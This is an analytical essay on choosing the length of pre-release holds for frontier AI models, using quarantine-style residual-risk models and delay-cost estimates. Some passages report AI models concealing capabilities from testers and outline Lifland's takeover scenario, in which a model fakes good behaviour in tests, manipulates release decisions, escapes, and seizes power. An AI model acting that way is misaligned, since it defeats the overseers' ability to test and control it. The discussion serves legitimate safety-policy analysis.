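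Lauer and colleagues did a slightly different calculation for quarantine. Among 10,000 people, each with a 1-in-100 chance of symptomatic infection, they expected 21.2 cases to appear after seven days of monitoring and 1.0 after 14 days. They divided by everyone who started monitoring, whereas the residual-risk formula divides by those still well at the end. The choice makes almost no difference when infections are rare, but it matters more for an AI model with a 20% chance of a dangerous capability, where dividing by all 1,000 models would give 5% instead of 5.9%.

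The numbers in this example are invented. A model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability, and the median time to find it, if it exists, is 30 days. One version uses an exponential curve for the time to discovery, and the other uses a lognormal curve with a log-scale standard deviation of 1.2 (a dispersion factor of 3.3). Under the lognormal curve, about two-thirds of discoveries come between day 9 and day 100. That spread is much wider than in the diseases Sartwell studied, which seems reasonable given how much the known AI cases vary.

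| Quiet days | Capabilities still hidden, exponential | Capabilities still hidden, lognormal | Residual risk, exponential | Residual risk, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 14 | 72% | 74% | 15% | 16% |
| 30 | 50% | 50% | 11% | 11% |
| 60 | 25% | 28% | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| 90 | 12.5% | 18% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| 180 | 1.6% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 270 | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.05% | 0.8% |

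On either curve, two weeks without a discovery reduce the risk only from 20% to about 15%. Anthropic has adopted a hold of this length, though mainly to slow AI research. If the median discovery time were three days, two weeks without a discovery would be very reassuring.

The residual risk is similar on both curves for the first two months and then diverges. It falls to 1% after about 139 days on the exponential curve and 244 days on the lognormal, and to 0.1% after about 239 and 723 days. The gap opens because the hazard is close to 2.3% per day on both curves at day 30, but by day 180 it has fallen to 0.9% on the lognormal and has not changed on the exponential.

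The starting probability, p, can matter even more than the curve. If p is 5%, the residual risk after 90 quiet days is 0.7% on the exponential curve and 0.9% on the lognormal. If p is 50%, the residual risk is 11% and 15%. Two developers who run identical tests and agree on how fast testers find things could therefore still reach estimates of residual risk that differ by a factor of more than ten.

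Developers have to estimate p. They can start from the share of past models with a known dangerous capability, but that share is too low if some capabilities remain undiscovered, and a new model is usually more capable than earlier ones. Developers would probably have to ask experts and use a range. Writing the range down before testing begins would help, because people who want to release a model can easily misremember their earlier estimates as more optimistic than they were.

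Each danger also needs its own calculation, since p and S(t) may differ between cyberattacks and help with pathogens. The risks add up, so if three possible dangers were independent and each had a 3% residual risk, the chance that the model had at least one of them would be about 9%.

### Why early data cannot settle the length

It would take a lot of data to tell which of the invented curves was right. Suppose researchers had 20 dated discoveries with no truncation and no uncertain dates, which is far better data than exists today. On average, 5.5 of the 20 would come in the first 14 days on the exponential curve and 5.3 on the lognormal. Both curves give 10 by day 30. By day 90 the averages are 17.5 and 16.4, a gap of 1.1 discoveries, but two sets of 20 from the same curve would often differ by more than that through chance alone.

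Waiting longer helps only to a limited extent, because even if the lognormal curve were correct, there would be about a one in four chance that none of the 20 discoveries took longer than 180 days. Researchers could then choose the exponential curve in good faith and set a hold more than three months too short for a 1% target.

Epidemiologists have run into this problem repeatedly. Lauer and colleagues found a median incubation period of 4.8 days for cases inside mainland China and 5.5 days for cases elsewhere. The time by which 97.5% of people had symptoms differed much more between the two groups, at 9.2 and 14.7 days respectively.

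*SARS incubation and quarantine times* (Farewell, Herzberg and colleagues, 2005) examined whether data could reveal a maximum incubation period for SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003, after which an exposed person was certainly safe. The study used 67 cases from Hong Kong with fairly precise exposure dates. Three had estimated incubation periods longer than the usual 10-day quarantine, and the longest was 14 days.

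Farewell and colleagues then fitted several types of curve, each cut off at some maximum, and found that apparently good evidence for a 20-day quarantine depended on choosing a lognormal curve. With that curve, any maximum above 19.5 days made the data more than ten times less plausible than a maximum of 14 days did. With a gamma curve, another common choice, every maximum above 14 days remained plausible. A more flexible family that included both curves could not rule out the longer maximums either. Even the lognormal curve no longer gave a precise limit once the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the dates.

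Day (2004), in *Predicting Quarantine Failure Rates*, avoided choosing a curve by considering a quarantine as long as the longest incubation period in a sample of n infections. For any disease, the expected share of later cases that outlast this quarantine is 1/(n + 1). With 35 infections, that is 2.8%, and the 95% upper limit is 8.2%. Health officials would need about 299 infections to be 95% confident that the share is below 1%.

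Day's formula, applied to the seven dated AI cases, gives an expected failure rate of one in eight for a hold of about 20 months, the longest delay on the list, with a 95% upper limit of 35%. The failure rate is the share of dangerous capabilities that testers would miss, so the risk left after a clean hold would be lower if many models had no such capabilities. But the formula assumes a fair and independent sample, which the AI cases are not, so the true failure rate could well be higher.

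### Where the model breaks

New elicitation techniques arrive irregularly, but the formula treats discovery as a smooth process in which every day makes some difference. Suppose the invented model again has a 20% starting risk, and testers spend the first 30 days trying every technique they know, which would find half of all dangerous capabilities. If they find nothing, the residual risk at day 30 is 11%. If no new technique appears for the next two months, the risk is still 11% at day 90, not the 3% or 4% in the table. Then someone publishes a technique that would reveal half of the remaining capabilities. If the testers try it for two days and find nothing, the risk falls to 5.9%.

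One can estimate the remaining risk by assuming an average rate at which new techniques for finding capabilities appear, such as one useful technique every six months, but the estimate then depends heavily on that rate. It also depends on whether the next technique finds the same kinds of capability as the last one. For example, a better harness for hacking tasks may reveal nothing about a model's capabilities in biology.

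The formula also counts days, although testing effort may be a better measure. S(t) falls even on days when nobody tests the model, which provide no evidence. The amount of effort may also depend on the results, because testers are likely to spend more time on a model that has done something suspicious and to stop early on one that seems harmless. Standard survival methods assume that the reason for ending observation is unrelated to how close the event was, which is probably false here. A developer that stops early on the models it trusts will have few chances to discover any dangerous capabilities they have.

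The most serious difficulty is that F(t) may never approach 1. Some capabilities may escape every test a developer can run during a hold, because they appear only among millions of users or because the model conceals them. If q is the share of dangerous capabilities that such tests would never find, the residual risk cannot fall below pq / (1 − p + pq). With p and q both at 20%, that minimum is 4.8%. On the exponential curve, the risk after 90 days without a finding would then be 7.0% instead of 3.0%. With p still at 20%, a hold of any length could reduce the risk to 1% only if q were below about 4%.

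Discovery records from testing are not enough to estimate q. In the same invented population of 1,000 models, 200 have a dangerous capability and testers eventually find 160 of them. The graph of quiet models flattens at 840, as it would if only 160 models were dangerous and testers had caught them all. But 40 of the 840 quiet models are still dangerous, and a user may discover one of those capabilities after release. The flat part of the graph is therefore less reassuring than in cancer research, where a patient who never relapses is cured for all practical purposes.

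## Estimating what delay costs and what it buys

In the invented example with a 30-day median, waiting from day 30 to day 90 cut the residual risk from 11% to 3% or 4%. Whether that reduction justifies 60 more days depends on what is lost by waiting, which differs between holds on release and holds on research.

If a developer holds every new model for 30 days before release, users get each model 30 days later than they otherwise would. The delays don't accumulate, because the developer keeps building later models at the same speed. If a waiting period slows development, however, the delay grows with each model.

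### Who pays for a day of delay

Users lose whatever the new model would have done for them beyond the old one. This loss is modest for most people but could be large for the sick. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, delaying those cures by even a month would lead to many deaths. But a 30-day hold on one model would probably delay them by less than 30 days, since medical researchers can keep using the previous model.

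Delaying release keeps a better tool for finding flaws from defenders, such as the people who maintain widely used software. A developer can give selected defenders early access, but a small hospital or software firm is unlikely to be included.

Holding a model costs the developer sales. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026, or about $178 million a day. A hold risks only part of that, because customers keep paying for the current models. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, a 30-day hold would cost about $530 million. The loss would be larger if customers left during the hold and stayed away, and they have alternatives. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model in September scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index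 and cost 60% as much.

Investors did not seem alarmed when Anthropic announced its 14-day wait and its delay to pretraining on 30 November. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that the shares rose about 8% in early trading. But they had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before, and one morning's trading is weak evidence.

Delaying a release means the public learns later what AI can do. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (2026) used METR's data to compare the best model that most Anthropic employees could use with the best one on public sale, day by day from late February to late September 2026. The employees' model was ahead by an average of about 5 points on a capability index. Voters and outside researchers were therefore forming their views of AI from weaker models than those already in use inside the company.

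Some of these losses might occur even without a hold. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. The company had also notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its AI agents. Slower work may lose little time overall if it prevents setbacks like these. But nobody has measured how many it would prevent, and Parrack's argument is about slowing research while continuing to release models, so it gives less support to a hold on release.

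### How far rivals trail

A hold keeps a dangerous capability from the public only until another developer releases a model that has it. Open-weight releases matter most, because anyone can download the models and remove the safeguards.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

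A hold protects the public until it ends or an open-weight rival reaches the same dangerous capability, whichever comes first. If the rival catches up 93 days after the hold begins, a 60-day hold gives 60 days of protection and a nine-month hold gives about 93. For hacking, where the lag is nearer 200 days, a nine-month hold gives about 200.

Holding a model after a rival has released a comparable one is less useful and can do harm, because attackers can download the rival's model while defenders outside the developer's partner list still can't use the held one. Continuing the hold makes sense if the held model is clearly better at the dangerous task, which is possible even when the two models have similar overall scores.

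Open-weight models' lag behind closed models could shrink. According to Mozilla, the length of task that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla also finds that the gap resets with each release cycle, so 11 months is only a rough estimate.

Published lags may also be shorter than the lag that matters for a hold. They usually start at the leading model's release, while a hold starts when training ends. Rivals also improve their models by training them on the outputs of better ones (distillation), which they can't do with a model they can't access. Lifland and colleagues put the US lead over China at 4 to 8 months but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because so much of its progress comes from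 American models and methods.

### When only the public waits

In *Beware delaying public deployment* (July 2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, warns about holding back only public releases. His main worry is an AI takeover, and he thinks a wide gap between a company's internal and public models may make one more likely.

Lifland describes a cycle in which a company uses a model internally for AI research, and the model helps build a stronger successor. The company then releases the successor. If the successor has the goal of seizing power and is able to, it does so. Otherwise, the company uses it for research and the cycle repeats. Each successor already has its goals by the time it is released.

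He illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. In it, a model called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor with bad goals. By December, company and government leaders defer to the successor, although humanity is not killed off until 2030. A safety check before a public release in 2029 would be far too late.

Lifland doubts that refusing to release any model until it is safe would work for a superhuman one. The model might behave well in tests to hide its goals, or manipulate the people deciding on its release. Competition would push the company to release something so useful, and the model could escape or be stolen. A company therefore has a better chance of stopping the process before it hands its research to a model with bad goals than afterward.

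Lifland cited Claude Mythos as an example of unnecessary delay. Anthropic began using the first version internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later. Lifland thought that the model posed no significant risk of global catastrophe and that Anthropic should probably have released it soon after training. He acknowledged that public release lets other companies use the model to speed up their research or distil it. He considered this a serious downside, and plausibly the biggest, but guessed that the benefits outweighed it.

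The case for delay is stronger when the worry is misuse by people. A public release gives attackers access on the same day as everyone else, and safeguards may have holes that nobody has found. Lifland grants that delay probably helps here in the near term. He thinks the best protection over the next few years might even be to keep public models well behind the frontier, so that defenders always have better ones. But he has doubts about the cost and about whether companies would stick to the policy. If a company held back several generations and then released a much better model, society would face a sudden jump in capabilities that it hadn't prepared for.

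The balance also differs between dangers. Attackers probably have a larger advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders much. In cybersecurity, refusals hinder defenders more because defenders often ask for the same things as attackers. So it makes sense to hold a model with dangerous biological abilities until its safeguards work, and to hold one with dangerous cyber abilities mainly to give defenders a head start.

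Lifland's argument makes a hold on release hard to justify if staff use the model for research during it, though it does not rule one out. He would prefer companies to release a model publicly before using it for AI research, at least when it can do most of that research. Brinton proposes making this a rule, like Patel's but without the 90 days of public use. Brinton concedes that the rule would not slow progress enough on its own, but expects it to cost companies little revenue.

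Such a rule would keep the public as well informed as the company's researchers. But it would also give the company a strong reason to rush its release tests, because every day of testing would delay its research too, so the rule would need a minimum testing period. It would also need to define public release. Otherwise, a company could sell a heavily restricted version at a price nobody would pay and then use the full model internally.

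### How a waiting period slows research

Researchers keep using the previous model during a waiting period, so a two-month wait loses less than two months of research progress. The loss is only the difference between the progress they would have made with the new model in that time and the progress they make with the old one.

To see how the delays build up, suppose each model takes eight months of work to build at today's speed, and each new model doubles the speed of research.

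| Model | Finished with no wait | Finished with a two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 8 | Month 8 | None |
| Second | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 month |
| Third | Month 14 | Month 16 | 2 months |
| Fourth | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months |
| Fifth | Month 15.5 | Month 19 | 3.5 months |

After the first model, researchers spend two months working at half the speed it would have allowed, which delays the second model by one month. They lose another month before the third. By the fourth model, the total delay is longer than the two-month wait. If each model raised the speed of research by only 10%, the same wait would hardly matter.

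The published forecasts follow the same pattern, with larger delays for later milestones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) covers two of the milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock forecast the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

| Milestone | Forecast by | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
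|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | Lifland | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland | About 4 weeks | About 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges. Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and calls this assumption generous. A rule that covered only major new models might delay progress less.

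The same modelling suggests that delaying one training run has a much smaller effect. Its median estimate of the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is two or three days, although Lifland suspects this is slightly too low. The company's other research continues during those six weeks, and the delay happens only once.

### What the forecasts assume

Both sets of forecasts use the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI will improve, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR estimate that the project's current forecasts rely on heavily. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. From this, all the update's forecasters concluded that AI able to replace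 the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks AI's share of the speed-up is below 50%. Researchers who work faster have more experiments to run, so a company with better AI also has reason to give them more computing power. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone raises the speed by about 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. If much of the recent speed-up came from computing power, a rule that only limits which AI model researchers use would delay progress less than the forecasts suggest. Tadepalli therefore favours limits on computing power for research.

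The model also assumes that computing grows on a fixed schedule and that AI quickly acquires research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth doing. Bodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant that splits this judgement into two parts: knowing which results from small experiments will hold at full scale, and knowing whether a better score reflects a better model. The second is hard to check and so hard to train. In the AI Futures model, taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Bodkin reduced this to 0.5 for the second part alone, which moved the date at which AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029.

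That 20-month shift is far larger than any delay in the table, but it concerns when the milestone arrives, not how much a wait would postpone it. A forecast can be badly wrong about the arrival date and still roughly right about the postponement, which depends mainly on how much each new model speeds up research.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a reason to think the speed-up is smaller than the model implies. He compared benchmark-based forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. The forecasts were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If AI helps less with real research than benchmarks suggest, a waiting period will delay progress less, but a company will also lose less by waiting. Lifland and colleagues see this as an advantage of such rules, which slow progress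 most when it is fastest and give people who doubt that AI will soon speed itself up less reason to object.

### What the extra time is worth

Amodei argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Current models are much better subjects for this research. Gould and Bostock reply that his waiting period would not provide that much time. Their figure is 126 days, about a third of a year.

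Limits on computing might gain more time than waiting periods. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting companies to using 15% of their computing to make models more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay by about a year the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has most of its effect later, when new models speed up research more.

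Extra time reduces risk only if people use it well. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models a company that divides its computing between customers, safety research and research on more capable models. In Gan's model, moving computing from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. More capable models still arrive on the same dates. The best rule tested that also slowed their development lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point.

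In Gan's model, extra safety work produces nearly all of the benefit and delay adds very little. The starting probabilities are assumptions, and the model limits how much service customers can lose, so a much longer delay might help more. Still, a company that announces a waiting period without adding safety staff or computing power leaves out what produced most of the benefit in the model.

### Waiting alone or together

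The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that Anthropic builds six more generations of models before it can no longer stop them, and that all progress stops during each wait. Six 14-day waits then add up to a delay of 84 days. He calls these assumptions optimistic, and the forecasts support that view, since Gould and Bostock get only 37 days when research continues on older models.

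Anthropic has presented the 14-day wait as a small first step and an experiment. Lifland wants a much longer wait but thinks this one is worthwhile, partly as practice. Calling it an experiment or practice is a reasonable defence if the company learns from it, for example, whether researchers keep to the rule and how often they disagree about what counts as safety work, but a poor one if the wait is still 14 days a year from now.

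Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt a period of 60 to 90 days until its competitors have to do the same. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delaying that, whatever others do. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, opposes a unilateral pause. He argues that a company needs a lead to take demanding precautions, and that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and take greater risks. Decker also thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he and Häggström disagree about the danger too.

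Simple arithmetic supports part of Decker's case. Suppose a leading company's wait delays its automation of AI research by two months, while a competitor one month behind does not wait. The less careful competitor then automates AI research first, only one month later than the leader would have without the wait. A 14-day wait is less likely to change who leads, so a company can try it alone at fairly low risk.

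Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing despite near-term losses but notes that sometimes it doesn't. A shared rule would depend less on any one company's willingness to accept such losses, because its direct competitors would have to wait too.

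If the rule covered only US companies, their lead over China could still shrink. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up much of a lead of 4 to 8 months, although Chinese companies would also slow down because they would have fewer new American models to copy. Parrack argues that the US could withstand the delay because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. One leading US company has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast with equally capable models. It could then make up the lost time, provided that export controls still limit China's chip supply.

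Lifland and colleagues estimate that the US can gain at most a year or so by slowing down on its own, whereas an agreement that included China could gain years and possibly decades. They also warn that during such a long agreement, computing power not used for AI research would accumulate. If the agreement then collapsed, companies could use all of it at once and make progress much faster than before.

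## Choosing the length

Once a developer has rough estimates of the residual risk and the cost of delay, it needs a rule for turning them into a number of days. It could hold the model until testers would have found a fixed share of dangerous capabilities, such as 95%. It could wait until the residual risk falls below a ceiling. Or it could keep testing as long as the benefit of another day exceeds the cost. The table applies these rules to the invented model from earlier, which has a 20% chance of a dangerous capability and an exponential discovery curve with a median of 30 days.

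| Method | What the developer has to know | Hold in the example | Who would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed percentile | The spread of discovery times | 130 days for the 95th percentile | A regulator who wants one number that is easy to check |
| Risk ceiling | The spread, and the chance that the capability exists | 139 days for a ceiling of 1% | People who would suffer the harm and gain little from early release |
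| Cost balance | All of that, plus the loss avoided and the cost of a day | 74 days if the loss avoided is worth 1,000 days of delay | Someone who answers for both the harm and the delay |

### A fixed percentile of discovery times

Setting the hold at a percentile requires the least information, because nobody has to agree on how dangerous a model is likely to be or how much harm a disaster would do. An inspector only has to count days. Public health has used this approach, and Haas cites smallpox research that discussed setting quarantine at the 95th percentile of incubation periods.

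Holding every model to the same percentile leaves very different risks. After a hold at the 95th percentile, the remaining risk is 0.05% if the model started with a 1% chance of having a dangerous capability, and 4.8% if it started with a 50% chance. A developer that used one percentile for every model would hold low-risk models too long or high-risk models too briefly.

The percentile also depends heavily on the curve. The 95th percentile is 130 days on the exponential curve but about seven months on the lognormal curve with the same median. Someone still has to choose the percentile, and moving from the 95th to the 99th adds 69 days on the exponential curve.

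### A ceiling on residual risk

A ceiling corrects the first of these faults because a model that is more likely to be dangerous has to wait longer. With a ceiling of 1%, the hold is 71 days if the starting probability is 5%, 139 days if it is 20%, and 199 days if it is 50%. But everyone has to agree on the starting probability, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to argue for a low one.

Estimates of residual risk can differ widely even for a well-studied disease. CDC's middle estimate was that 1.4% of an infected person's transmission would remain after 10 days of COVID-19 quarantine without a test. *Estimating the generation interval from the incidence rate* put the figure below 0.05%, and suggested that CDC's was too high because the model behind it assumed too wide a spread of times between infections. With a ceiling of 0.1%, people could have left quarantine on day 10 by the paper's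 estimate and on about day 14 by CDC's.

A regulator who promises to keep risk under a ceiling can't also promise a date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a monthly ceiling on the chance that people lose control of AI. In Gan's scenario, staying under the ceiling delays development by a year if safety research is as productive as assumed, by 25 months if it is half as productive, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Under rules that instead fix how companies use their computing, the dates stay the same and the risk varies. A hold involves the same trade-off. If testers find capabilities half as fast as expected, getting down to the 1% ceiling takes 278 days instead of 139.

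Small risks also accumulate. Gan's ceiling of about 4.9% a month would allow a total probability of catastrophe as high as 77% over 30 months, although the probability under the simulated policies was much lower. If a developer released ten models, each with an independent 1% residual risk of having a dangerous capability, the chance that at least one had such a capability would be almost 10%.

### Balancing expected harm against delay

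To weigh the risk of release against the losses from delay, let L be the loss that people avoid if testers find the capability before release instead of after, and let c be the loss from one day of delay, including lost sales and the benefits that users and defenders go without. Let r be the residual risk after the quiet days so far, and h the hazard rate of discovery.

For testers to find a dangerous capability tomorrow, the model has to have one and they have to find it that day. The chance of both is r × h. A discovery saves L, so one more day of testing saves r × h × L on average and costs c. The developer should keep holding the model while

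r × h × L > c

Only the ratio of L to c matters, so L can be measured in days of delay. For the developer in the earlier illustration, which lost about $530 million in sales over a 30-day hold, 1,000 days of delay would equal about $18 billion in lost sales. That figure excludes losses to users.

In the invented example, h is always 2.3% a day and r starts at 20%, so the chance of a discovery on the first day is about 1 in 216. If L is equivalent to less than about 216 days of delay, even the first day of holding does more harm than good, and the developer should not hold the model at all. If L is equivalent to 1,000 days, the expected benefit of the first day is equivalent to 4.6 days. The benefit shrinks as days without a discovery lower the residual risk, and by day 74 the expected benefit of holding for another day is equivalent to only one day of delay.

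| L, in days of delay | Length of hold | Residual risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Below 216 | None | 20% |
| 300 | 17 days | 14% |
| 1,000 | 74 days | 4.3% |
| 10,000 | 175 days | 0.4% |

Raising the stakes, L, from 1,000 to 10,000 days adds only about 100 days to the hold, because on this curve 100 quiet days cut a small residual risk to roughly a tenth.

The exact length of the hold makes little difference in these two cases. If L is worth 1,000 days, the 74-day hold gains the equivalent of about 98 days of delay over no hold, and a hold of 60 or 90 days gains only about two days less. If L is worth 300 days, the 17-day hold gains just three days over no hold.

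The choice of whose losses to count matters more. Suppose the true value of L is 10,000 days, but nine-tenths of the harm would fall on strangers and the developer doesn't count it. The developer would then set L at 1,000 days and release the model after 74 days instead of 175. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set L.

The speed of discovery can push the length either way. With L at 1,000 days, the hold changes as follows:

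| Median time to discovery | Length of hold |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 41 days |
| 30 days | 74 days |
| 60 days | 84 days |
| 120 days | 31 days |
| More than about 139 days | None |

At first, slower discovery lengthens the hold because testers need more time to learn the same amount. But once discovery is slow enough, each day of testing finds too little to be worthwhile.

The last row does not by itself justify releasing the model, which still has a 20% chance of a dangerous capability. The calculation shows only that waiting is a poor way to find it. The formula compares another day of testing with release now, so the developer has to consider separately whether to release the model at all. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes both extremes for ordinary software. If delay is very costly, the cheapest policy is not to test, and if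 failures after release are very costly compared with the system's usefulness, it is better not to use the system.

### Similar rules for software and cyber defence

Software companies face an easier version of the problem. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) works through a rule, published by Dalal and Mallows in 1988, that testers should continue until the saving from finding bugs before release no longer covers the cost of another day. In a simulated program with 1,250 bugs, if finding a bug before release saves a fifth of the cost of a testing day, testers should stop after 82 days, when they have found 989 bugs and expect about 261 to remain. If each early find saves the cost of a whole testing day, they should continue until they expect about 52 to remain.

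Shipping with 261 bugs is reasonable if the company can fix them cheaply later, but reckless if one of them could help start an epidemic. Software testers also find hundreds of bugs, so they can see how quickly discoveries are slowing down. Testers of a held model may find nothing, which would leave them without such a record for estimating h.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long to hold a release so that defenders can prepare, weighing the benefit of the hold against the delay. It assumes that defenders get a new AI model immediately and attackers get it some weeks later. Defenders try to patch software flaws before attackers exploit them. For Claude Mythos Preview, the estimated best head start was 24 weeks.

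That number depends heavily on uncertain inputs. It assumes two software flaws, and with only one the best head start is 12 weeks. Five simulated experts, all run on one AI model, estimated what each model could do. Landolt and colleagues chose the cost of delay rather than measuring it. They tried a range of values and picked one for which the best answer was neither immediate release nor the longest possible wait. The finding that a head start helps is more reliable than the estimate of how long it should be, since it held in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied the experts' estimates.

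### When the rule stops too early

The formula only compares stopping today with waiting one more day. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, explains that stopping today is the best choice if this comparison favours stopping now and would favour it on every later day too. The chapter's example is a person fishing in a lake with a known number of fish, where every hour costs money. If the remaining fish become no easier to catch as time passes, the person should stop when the number left times the hazard rate falls to the hourly cost. Continuing won't become worthwhile later, because the number left can only fall.

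A hold on an AI model works the same way if r × h falls steadily, as it does on the exponential curve, where h is constant and r falls with each day that passes without a discovery. But h may rise at first. Suppose testers need 20 days to recruit novices and build a safe stand-in task, and can find nothing before then. On day 0 the chance of a discovery the next day is zero, so a developer that followed the formula would release the model at once, however large L was. If discovery follows the usual curve after that and L is equivalent to 1,000 days of delay, the right hold is 94 days, which is better than immediate release by the equivalent of about 78 days of delay.

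If the developer's estimates are correct, the formula can err only by favouring release too early. According to *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, whenever looking one step ahead favours continuing, continuing is right. A developer can therefore trust the formula when it favours another day of testing, but should check further ahead before releasing. The simplest check is to compare release today with a hold to each possible later date, and to continue if any later date is better. This check is also useful late in a hold. If testers have run out of ideas but a much better harness is due within two weeks, it may still be worth waiting for.

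### The power to withdraw a model

L is the extra loss from finding a capability after release instead of before, so it depends on what the developer can still do after release. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can restrict it or switch it off. Suppose the loss would be equivalent to 10,000 days of delay if nobody could withdraw the model, and withdrawal would prevent 90% of it. L is then 1,000 days, and the hold in the example falls from 175 days to 74. If withdrawal would prevent 98% of the loss, L falls to 200 days and the hold is no longer worthwhile.

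Nobody can withdraw open weights, so L stays at the full 10,000 days for them. The same model could therefore need a short hold before its developer offers it as a service and a much longer one before anyone publishes its weights.

A developer should be careful about claiming a figure like 98%. Withdrawal prevents no harm until the developer learns of the problem, and an attacker who finds a dangerous capability has good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic took 72 days to notice Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the police. Withdrawal also can't take back instructions that someone has already copied, so it is more useful against attacks that need continued access to the model, such as a long hacking campaign, than against those that need its help only once.

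If an open-weight rival catches up during the hold, L also falls, so a developer that had planned to wait 175 days should probably end the hold early.

### Benefit per day of quarantine

Epidemiologists have compared quarantine lengths without putting a price on harm. In *Quantifying the impact of quarantine duration on COVID-19 transmission*, Ashcroft, Lehtinen and colleagues (2021) modelled the share of transmission prevented by quarantining an infected person and divided it by the number of days spent in quarantine. They assumed that contacts entered quarantine three days after exposure. Release on day 10 prevented 90.1% of transmission, and a longer quarantine could raise this to at most 90.8%, because some transmission happens before quarantine starts.

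Release on day 7 gave the highest benefit per day. On the paper's curve, four days of quarantine ending on day 7 prevent an average of about 17% of transmission per day, compared with about 13% per day for seven days ending on day 10. The best release day ranged from 6 to 8, depending on the delay before quarantine.

Ashcroft and colleagues also found that, without testing, the best length does not depend on the share of people in quarantine who are infected. Halving that share halves the benefit of every length, so the ranking of lengths stays the same. They therefore called it misguided to shorten quarantine on the grounds that few people in it are infected. That is correct for their measure, which ranks lengths but can't show whether any of them is worthwhile. Under the cost balance, the best length depends heavily on the share. In the AI example, lowering the starting probability from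 20% to 5% shortens the hold from 74 days to 7.

Benefit per day is a poor guide to how long to hold a model. In quarantine, it peaks at an intermediate length because infected people transmit little at first, then a lot, then little again. On the exponential curve, the first day of testing is the most productive and each later day adds less, so benefit per day is highest for the shortest possible hold. Ashcroft and colleagues found the same for travellers returning from a week abroad, some of whom were already infectious when they arrived. They present benefit per day as only one possible measure and leave the choice to policymakers.

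People may also leave quarantine earlier than officials intended. *Should I stay or should I go?* (Kretzschmar and Müller, 2021) reports that adherence to 14-day quarantines declined towards the end. Similarly, if a company announces a 175-day hold but drops it on day 60, the effective length is 60 days.

### Different lengths for different stakes

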